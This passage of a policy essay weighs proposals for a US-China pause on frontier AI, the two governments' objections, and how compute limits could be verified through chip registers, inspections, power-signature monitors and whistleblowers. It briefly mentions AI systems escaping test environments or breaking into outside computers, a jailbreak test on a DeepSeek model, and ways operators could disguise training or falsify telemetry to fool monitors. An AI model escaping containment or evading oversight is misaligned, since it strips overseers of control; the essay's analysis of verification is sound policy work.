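| **What triggers a stop** | The agreement takes effect | AI reaches the level of top human experts, in 2035 | An institute finds an unacceptable risk |
| **Scope** | Large training runs, research towards superintelligence, chips | Frontier training and research, chips, later economic growth | Models above a compute threshold |
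| **Members** | United States and China first, then as many states as possible | United States and China first, then other states with major AI programmes or chip industries | Any state, but must include the United States and China |
| **Who decides** | A council of the United States and China, by consensus | The two governments jointly, with no stated procedure | National safety institutes |
| **Length** | Unlimited, possibly decades | About five years, longer if safety is unsolved | No set length |
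| **Voluntary for states** | Joining, and leaving after giving up large chip clusters | Joining, though rivals could destroy newer data centres if the deal failed | Joining; no exit terms proposed |
| **Binding on companies** | Training limits, research bans, monitored chips | Capability ceiling, audited data centres, published methods | Audits, orders to pause, reports on customers |

Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, whereas Plan A builds AI that can do this research and then relies on it. Scher and colleagues had already rejected a short pause in which AI solves the safety problem. They argue that early human-level systems might not be capable enough and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also need to make those systems trustworthy or get honest work out of untrustworthy ones, and Scher and colleagues think neither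 is likely. They call relying on this "an irresponsible gamble". Plan A partly addresses the criticism by allowing years instead of months for the work and by guarding the AIs heavily, but people would still have to build those AIs before they know how to make them safe.

The choice between an immediate halt and Plan A depends heavily on how long an agreement could last. Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues. Suppose a race has a 60% chance of catastrophe, and an immediate halt is perfectly safe unless it collapses into a race. The halt would then carry less risk than Plan A's 15% only if its chance of collapse was below 25%. That means a risk of collapse of less than about 3% a year if the halt had to last ten years, or just under 1% a year if it had to last thirty. People who fear AI equally can therefore disagree about when to stop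 if they disagree about how long an agreement would hold. These figures rest on one forecaster's guesses, and someone who doubted that guards could contain human-level AI would put Plan A's risk much higher.

Governments could sign the conditional treaty without settling that dispute, but they would have to agree on which test results justify a stop. If the tests failed to detect the danger, the treaty would not trigger the pause that both of the other designs provide.

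## Would the United States and China both agree?

All three designs depend on the United States and China, but by early December 2026 neither government had offered to pause or slow AI development. They had agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to warn each other about incidents. Their officials have given several reasons for going no further, and an agreement could address only some of them.

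### American objections

On 8 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, dismissed a pause. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a think tank that wants the two countries to discuss pacing, points out in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that this is a prediction about China. He might therefore change his mind if China cooperated, though the think tank concedes that he might not.

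A week later House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). A Chinese halt that Americans could check would answer Johnson's objection about China. It might not satisfy Bessent, who also said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Anyone who believes that will refuse a deal that lets China catch up, even if China keeps its word.

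President Trump objects to international rules in principle. At the United Nations in September he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and in Shenzhen two months later he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue with other countries must not "drift toward global governance". China's agreement to pause would not remove this objection. But a pact under which each government polices its own companies needs no global regulator, so it has a better chance with this administration than a treaty with a powerful central body.

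A slowdown would also be expensive. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin cites a projection that AI capital spending will reach as much as 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. AI shares fell in the days after Amodei's September essay.

Still, the administration has restricted American companies when it saw a reason to. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The think tank describes the result as a secret licensing system for frontier models.

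### Chinese suspicions

Chinese officials have been less direct. Asked about Amodei's essay on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. He called for the "open and inclusive development" of AI and said that fear-mongering and vicious competition would only get in the way of governing it.

President Xi Jinping has spoken more plainly about the danger, saying at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party has a selfish reason to care, because an American company could rush out a model that nobody can control, and the resulting chaos could threaten the party's rule. This is a plausible guess, but Chinese leaders have not said it themselves.

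The closest thing to a list of Chinese terms is a post from around the start of September by the state broadcaster, China Central Television. It called on both countries to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. It also said the United States had to prove that any rules would bind American companies equally. Before asking China to restrict its models, it said, the United States should investigate firms such as Anthropic and subject them to outside audits. The Center for American Progress considers the condition on investigations and audits mostly met, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law requires outside audits of frontier models from January 2028. That seems generous, since one state's law that does not yet apply is unlikely to reassure Beijing, especially while the federal rules remain secret.

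*Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, treats calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the newspaper that when it gets harder to stay ahead, "you want everyone else to slow down". Another analyst, quoted in its article *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), said the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into "lasting institutional barriers". The newspaper cites as evidence Anthropic's enormous purchases of computing power and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in the same month.

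Ma also predicted that no company would slow down, but OpenAI has since shelved a model and Anthropic has delayed one. The charge about dominance is harder to dismiss. In his essay, Amodei says that democracies must stay ahead of China and supports continued controls on the chips China can buy. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that a slowdown on those terms would keep China behind.

In the Huxiu commentary *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), Li Yuhua warns that if a joint slowdown relied on model tests, compute monitoring and outside auditors, existing American standards could become the international ones and limit how far China could catch up. The title compares the proposal to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's side planned to kill the guest. According to the same commentary, Trump called the slowdown campaign a sick conspiracy that would benefit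 China most, so people in each country suspect that the proposal serves the other.

### Three summits and very little on paper

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. The first meeting, in May, led to talks between officials about AI. During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about incidents.

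The American and Chinese announcements of the dialogue are almost identical except for the name of the technology. In *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, the White House (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of artificial intelligence. The Chinese list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" as its seventh item.

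The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory but did little damage, officials would likely argue during the incident about whether it qualified. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would let the two sides compare how they test advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

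The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" and had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for more coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated that people must keep control.

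A day later Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this. Voice of America did not find it in any written statement released after the talks (2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*), and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The public evidence for the agreement is therefore one American official's recollection. Even if both armies honour the agreement, it restricts only how they use AI and does not slow the companies that build it.

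### Why the leader and the follower want different terms

American and Chinese models are fairly close in capability, but the two countries are far apart in the hardware they have to build better ones. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. *2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, put the lead at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Qi cites, found a gap of only 2.7% in overall performance between the best American and Chinese models. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since a small difference in test scores can take months of work to close.

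The hardware gap is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips use more power for the same work. According to an analysis cited by Anthropic, Huawei's 2026 output will provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027. But these figures compare single sites and single manufacturers, and Chinese companies have also been using Nvidia chips in other countries. Anthropic attributes China's good models to talented researchers, gaps in the export controls, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better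 one.

How a slowdown affects the American lead depends on what the two sides agree to limit. Suppose the lead is nine months, the middle of Amodei's range, and both countries would advance at the same speed without an agreement.

| Terms | China's lag after two years, in months of normal progress | Time for China to reach today's American level |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 9 | 9 months |
| Both stop where they are | 9 | Never, while the pause lasts |
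| Both advance at half speed | 9 | 18 months |
| Both may go as far as today's American level | 0 | 9 months |

A freeze would preserve the American lead. Halving both countries' pace of development would double the time China needs to reach the level the United States has now, even though it sounds fair. A common ceiling on capabilities would close the gap, because American companies would have to wait while Chinese ones caught up. Bessent and Johnson would presumably reject a ceiling for that reason, and Chinese analysts already object to a freeze and to a halved pace.

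Limits on compute cause the same disagreement. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter export controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That ratio would stay the same if both countries halved the compute they used for training, but the United States would give up far more if both accepted the same cap.

Each country's willingness to agree also depends on how it expects the race to go. Anthropic thinks China's shortage of chips will hold it back increasingly, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and discover better algorithms. If so, China should welcome a freeze now, before the gap widens, and the United States would be giving something up. *Global Times* thinks China is catching up, in which case China would lose its chance to draw level. They can't both be right, but if each government believes its own side's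 forecast, both will turn down a freeze, expecting to do better by carrying on.

### What the chip controls are for

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China under its last three administrations. Chinese laboratories had been using data centres abroad to work with Nvidia chips they could not import. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that if the Chinese laboratory Moonshot lost all access to these overseas chips, it would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese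 AI model development*, 2026). In early December, Congress was considering even stricter controls.

Supporters say the controls allow American companies to slow down for longer by extending their lead over China. Anthropic thinks tighter controls and measures against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A six-week delay by every American company would then use up 6% to 12% of the lead, about half the share it would use now. With a 24-month lead, American companies could all stop for a year and still be a year ahead.

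But a longer lead doesn't mean anyone will use it for safety. American companies are also racing each other, and the leader would be just as worried about the company in second place. The controls provide time for a slowdown only if the government or the companies also agree to slow down; otherwise they just help the United States win.

The opposing argument is that the controls make any American offer coercive. If China must choose between accepting limits on its AI and falling further behind for lack of chips, it is not joining freely, whether or not its signature is legally valid. The timing of the November rule didn't help. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that both leaders spoke warmly but reached no settlement on chips or export controls.

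The American defence is that the controls came first. The government did not impose them to obtain a pause, and it has not threatened to tighten them if China refuses one. That distinction matters, but it would disappear if the United States offered to relax the controls in exchange for a signature and tightened them whenever China hesitated. It would be cleaner to decide which controls American security requires with or without a pause, keep those whatever China decides, and offer something extra for joining, such as chips for medical or scientific work in monitored data centres. China would still be negotiating under pressure, but refusing would not take away anything it already had.

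The controls may also lose their bargaining value over time. DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, said in December that Huawei's newest chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). Answering customers' questions is easier than training a frontier model, so this doesn't show that China can do without Nvidia. But if Chinese factories catch up, an American offer of chips will be worth much less than it is now.

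### A democratic lead or a wider process

Anthropic argues that democracies need to lead in AI before they can negotiate well. Whichever countries build the best systems will shape the rules for using them, and the Chinese government already uses AI for censorship and repression. A close race would also pressure companies to skip safety work and make governments afraid to regulate. Anthropic therefore thinks safety talks with China are most likely to be productive when the American lead is large. As evidence that Chinese companies are less careful, it notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. In an American government test using a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

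Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The argument about close races does have independent support. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states that know they are far apart compete less. But a large lead also makes a freeze less attractive to the country behind. Anthropic wants democracies to have the lead so that they can get "favorable terms", but the more those terms favour one side, the less reason the other has to accept or keep to them.

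In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) argues against an earlier essay by Amodei, which proposed that democracies coordinate their rules, share chips among themselves and restrict access for adversaries. Ryan writes that an AI-designed disease would not stop at the coalition's borders, and that a coalition can't inspect laboratories in countries it excludes. The nuclear powers built the International Atomic Energy Agency to work with rivals as well as friends. Ryan wants a UN General Assembly process on checking frontier AI, with a leading role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks, and eventually a body with wide membership that could restrict the most dangerous systems.

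The Biological Weapons Convention sets an awkward precedent, because the United States rejected a draft inspection system for it in 2001 after a decade of negotiations. Ryan's answer is that if verification is hard, governments should start on it early. That's sensible, and the case for including rivals also applies to a pause, because a pause without China would leave Chinese companies free to carry on. But the proposed UN-backed body would have power over AI systems, which Trump and Kratsios have ruled out. Two governments could instead agree on limits first and bring in others later, as Plan A and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues both suggest.

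### What other governments have offered

Other governments have been more willing to sign statements on AI. At the UN in September, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" the next day. On 23 November he went further and asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His request does not oblige any government to negotiate, let alone to stop anything.

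The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and neither did Google or Meta. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Each signatory can decide when testing is appropriate, so it is hard to see how anyone could break the testing promise.

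Britain's proposal is the least developed, but Britain can raise it with both the United States and China at the G20, a group of large economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the group to seek a **Manchester Compact**. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. That list does not include a speed limit, and no country has committed to the compact so far. The United States may also resist it, since Stan reports that it has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

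These efforts could still help if the United States and China wanted a deal. The UN declaration and Burnham's speech call for human control in almost the same words as Xi, and American officials accept that demand at least for major military operations. The companies that signed the Paris Call have agreed in principle to share the kind of warning that the new US-China channel is supposed to carry.

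### The smallest deal both could accept

Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress proposed five modest outcomes: an emergency line for AI, an agreed definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, a joint promise to publish research on keeping AI under control, and a joint statement by the presidents. The two governments have agreed on the emergency line. They also have a regular dialogue, but neither has said it will cover pacing. The definition is probably the most useful of the remaining proposals, because it was China's first condition and the emergency line needs one anyway.

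The smallest deal that would slow anything down could build on that channel. Its terms might be:

1. Both governments define a serious incident narrowly, for example as an AI system breaking into outside computers or escaping from a test environment.
2. When a serious incident happens in either country, its government tells the other within a fixed number of days.
3. The company responsible stops training the model involved until it has found and fixed the cause.
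4. Either government can leave at short notice.

This design fits what both sides have said better than any of the larger ones. It avoids the global regulator that Trump would reject and the general halt that Johnson would oppose. It would bind American companies, as Chinese state television demanded, and would probably bind them first, since the best-known incidents so far happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies paused training after such incidents in 2026 without any treaty, so the United States would be promising little more than its companies have already done. The two governments also would not have to settle their dispute over chips.

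It would also do little to slow the race, because each incident would stop one company for only a few weeks and development would continue at full speed between incidents. Under a stronger version, an incident in either country would trigger a short joint pause on similar work at companies in both. The two governments would then have to prevent a trailing country from declaring an incident just to halt the leader. Even the weaker version relies on each government to report failures that its rival might never otherwise hear about.

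## How could each side check that the other had stopped?

Neither Washington nor Beijing would halt its own companies just because the other had promised to do the same. Each would want verification, a way to check that the other was keeping the agreement without relying on its word. Inspectors would start with chips, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of them and only a few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) split the job into three parts: making sure that known chips are used within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden chips, which is the part they expect to fail first.

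*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys verification methods. Most of the technical ones still need years of research, but inspectors with enough access to data centres could do much of the same checking now. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements on AI, even soon, if they wanted to badly enough. Many people who write about verification want a pause to be possible, so their optimism deserves some suspicion, though they are frank about the gaps in the methods.

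An inspectorate could build up its checks in this order:

| Step | What it detects | What it needs | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and sites | Only what each side admits to | A legal duty on owners to report | Possible now |
| Compare with production and sales | Chips missing from the declaration | Records from chip makers and sellers | Possible now, with gaps for older chips |
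| Inspect sites | Missing or extra chips at a known site | Entry for foreign inspectors, cameras, seals | Possible now |
| Check what the chips are doing | Banned training on declared chips | Meters, limits on networks, or secure hardware | Prototypes and proposals |
| Search for undeclared sites | Hidden data centres | Satellites, electricity records, spies, whistleblowers | Works for large sites, poorly for small ones |

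### Which clusters matter

How small a cluster inspectors have to worry about depends on the training limit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10^24 FLOP. It gives the speed of an H100 chip as 989 trillion operations per second when the chip works with 16-bit numbers. Using less precise 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the speed, but in practice a chip manages only about half its top speed during training, so the two corrections cancel. Thirty days is 2.592 million seconds. The number of chips that would reach the limit in a month is therefore

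10^24 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 2.592 × 10^6) ≈ 390.

With 16-bit numbers it would take 780 H100s. At 2025 prices, 390 H100s cost about $12 million, which many companies and every government could afford. A violator willing to take a year would need only 32. Counting only the giant data centres would therefore not be enough to enforce this limit, which helps explain why the draft sets its threshold for declaring a cluster at 16 H100s. Smaller groups of chips can stay where they are, as long as nobody combines them.

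Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, a model that 390 chips can train in a month today would need 130 chips next year and about 14 in three years, which is below the threshold for declaring a cluster. If that continued, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

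### From declarations to sales records

Under the draft, each government would register the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in every covered cluster. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Governments have exchanged lists like this before. The Washington Naval Treaty included inventories of warships, and under the START I treaty of 1991 the Americans and Soviets told each other where their long-range nuclear weapons were.

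A government could leave chips out of its declaration, so inspectors would compare it with the records of companies that make and sell chips. Public researchers at Epoch AI have already done a rough version of this. According to their figures, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, there are about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably have traceable owners too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If those were all as fast as H100s, they would be enough for more than 2,500 clusters of 390 chips each. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be, and the sites Epoch has identified hold only 15% of the total.

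Governments could track chips better by demanding sales records, but smuggled chips would still be a problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The Chinese government might not know where all of them are either, so an incomplete Chinese register would not prove that China was cheating.

New chips are much easier to track. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Under the draft, a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China is building its own supply chain, so its factories would need inspectors too. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking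 chips to hunting for secret data centres, partly because so few companies are in the supply chain.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would build a "Compute Pause Button" on the same supply chain. Their proposal combines three kinds of control:

- **Traceability:** a global register of chips, records of everyone who has held them, and identity checks on customers who buy or rent computing power.
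- **Regulation:** export controls, and limits on how many chips factories may make.
- **Hardware:** chips that refuse to exceed a set amount of computing, run only approved models, or stop working unless the owner holds a valid licence.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to income tax. The rules are like the tax code, the built-in limits are like an employer withholding tax from wages, and the inspections are like an audit. Withholding is attractive because it prevents most cheating, whereas an audit only discovers it. But they acknowledge that the hardware controls in particular are not all ready. Most of the chips already in use would also lack them, so for the first few years the system would depend mainly on registers and inspectors.

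### Inside a declared data centre

Inspectors at a declared site would first count the chips, then install cameras and seals so that nobody could remove any unseen. None of this requires new technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. Under the draft, inspectors would start with the largest sites, covering clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100. The pause would therefore be least certain in its early phase, when a 390-chip cluster might go unregistered for over three months although it needs only one month to reach the limit.

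Inspectors who know where the chips are still can't tell whether they are training a new model or running an old one for customers, which the draft allows. Scher and Thiergart find one of the simplest checks especially promising: inspectors could let small groups of chips, perhaps 128 at a time, communicate quickly within the group but only slowly with anything outside it. Chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data during training, whereas a finished model sends out little more than text, so a large training run would become very inefficient but customers would still get their answers. This would need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

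Power use can also help show whether chips are training a model. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again, often about once a second. Their power use rises and falls with this cycle, a pattern that is absent when chips run a model for customers. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it running 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of program. From five seconds of data, their software could distinguish between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

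Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached about 98% using only the readings that chips already report, which is cheaper. But the chips' owner controls the software that reports those readings and could falsify them. An inspector's own sensor avoids this problem but requires access to the building. Both methods did worse against some attempts to disguise training. In the hardest case, Rahman and Tajdari's method detected only 43% of the training. Gargiulo and Kulp's method detected between 48% and 88% in their hardest case, depending on the model, and at least 98% after they added a second test.

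An inspector cannot anticipate every way to disguise banned training, so the software in Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, learns only what the permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings of banned training and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals. The method also relies on a recording of the permitted work, and if someone has tampered with that recording, the monitor can miss training without giving any sign that it has failed.

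A single power meter for a whole building would be more practical. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated one (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) and detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide. The most effective disguise they tested often worked for five minutes at a time, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model, which would raise the 390 chips in the example to between about 750 and 1,430. These results come from simulated power data, and other machines whose power use has a similar rhythm could trigger false alarms.

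All these methods check for training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training a model and running it may stop being useful, because models increasingly gain ability from extra computing while they run. An operator could then truthfully show that its data centre was training nothing, even while the centre was doing work that the pause was meant to stop.

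### Looking for what nobody declared

The cameras and meters are useless at a site that inspectors don't know about. Satellites can find large sites, since a data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers, which are rare on a building of its size. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings. In one open study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites are also hard to identify from electricity records, because the world has perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 data centres of at least 0.1 megawatts, as well as factories and other businesses that use power around the clock.

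Published proposals set training limits between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The table repeats the earlier calculation for that range and adds a rough judgement based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates.

| Training limit | H100s that would reach it in 30 days | Chance of finding a hidden site that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 390 | Low |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,900 | Fairly low |
| 10^26 FLOP | 39,000 | Good, unless the owner conceals it well |
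| 10^27 FLOP | 390,000 | High |

A low limit is therefore harder to enforce, but that does not make it a worse choice. The sites that are hardest to find can also do the least, so the largest site that a government could hide matters more. A secret project with 10,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in about four months. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out a well-hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Their figures come from public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

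Informants are often the best source of evidence. A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, suppliers and engineers, and any of them might talk. The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop them from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to them and their families. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, also suggests paying informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, giving each 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Informants would probably be less forthcoming in China than in the United States, so this check would be better at detecting American violations than Chinese ones.

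Combining several checks makes a secret site more likely to be found. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites, sales records and whistleblowers each had a 40% chance of exposing one within a year. If the three were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. In practice they would not be fully independent, because a government careful enough to defeat one would probably be careful about the others too.

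A tip is only useful if inspectors can follow it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse. No member has ever used this right. The AI draft also provides for **challenge inspections**, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 a year in each country. But the United States and China would both have to approve each one, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. A treaty that relied on these inspections would need to remove that veto.

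### Why research is harder to check

Better algorithms can undo a limit on computing, but checking that nobody is developing them is harder than checking for large training runs. Scher cites an analysis of the technical advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. That is well below the size at which the draft requires a cluster to be declared, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

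Some things would make the task easier, though. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to find out which ones work at scale. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people matter for frontier research, few enough for inspectors to know many of them by name. Most people also obey the law, and Scher's informal guess is that making the research a crime would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

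Scher lists 28 methods of checking. For secret projects, the most useful are probably whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, both of which already exist. For known AI companies, Scher favours software that reads their code and reports only signs of forbidden research. Inspectors could also review the code for any training on monitored chips and look for methods not published before the pause. This would keep a discovery made in a secret laboratory off the largest clusters, where it would be most valuable, though it would not prevent the discovery itself. Other methods on the list are much weaker, such as lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening.

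Automating AI research would make a secret project harder to detect. While people do the research, such a project needs both experts and chips, and either could reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, it needs only the chips, so there are fewer people who could be interviewed or blow the whistle. An AI system is also easy to copy, and a small one may run on an ordinary computer. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a pause agreed now would face some of this problem from the start.

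Inspectors would then need to know what AI systems were working on. Companies already scan conversations for signs that someone is trying to make a biological weapon, and could scan for AI research in a similar way. Proving to a foreign inspector that the scan covers everything would be far harder, though monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring people. Scher and Thiergart suggest training AI systems to refuse work that breaks an international agreement. They think a few years of effort might achieve this for the models of 2024, but it could be extremely hard for more capable ones. Every advance that governments allowed would make the pause harder to check, which gives them another reason to stop before AI can do the research unaided.

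### What would inspectors learn?

Inspections might reveal much more to a rival than whether a company had stopped training. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, the draft would let the international inspectorate see the code and data and ask for copies of the model, including the finished one. It requires access logs and protection against copying, but it also requires the inspectorate to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. An American company that asked permission for a medium-sized training run could therefore end up giving its methods, and perhaps the model itself, to the Chinese government. A Chinese company would face the same risk with the American government, so large companies might well prefer to train nothing above the threshold.

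Sensors can also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used similar physical signals to work out a model's design, recover its weights and reconstruct what users typed. A slow meter on the whole building should reveal less than a fast sensor on each chip, though it gives the inspector less evidence.

Military sites are the most awkward to check. Armies and intelligence agencies run computers well above the 16-chip line, often for purposes unrelated to AI, and will not want foreigners near them. The draft would allow fewer visits and more automated checks at sensitive sites. This may be the only way to get governments to sign, but it means the weakest checks would apply where a government could most easily keep a secret. Scher and colleagues worry that other countries would consider the arrangement unfair.

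Checking on research is more personally intrusive. Inspectors might interview scientists, track where they work, and place auditors in their laboratories, as Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to do with evaluators they choose themselves. Scher lists methods that go further, including monitoring software on work computers, undercover operations, and secure offices where researchers may not bring their own phones. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers to repress political opponents or suppress legitimate research. Information about scientists that reassures a rival government could also help their own government control them.

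### Revealing only whether a rule was kept

Several designs are meant to let inspectors check compliance without seeing the underlying information. The sensor at the Soviet missile plant did this under the INF Treaty. An AI equivalent would show that a data centre had followed the rules without exposing its code, its models or its customers' conversations.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway that would sit on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would work in four steps:

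1. The gateway turns all the data that passes through it into hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint. Anyone with the original data can calculate it again, but nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the data.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. The link to the inspectors also feeds a copy to the operator, who can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
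3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility checks that the data fits both the hashes and the rules, without showing it to the inspectors.

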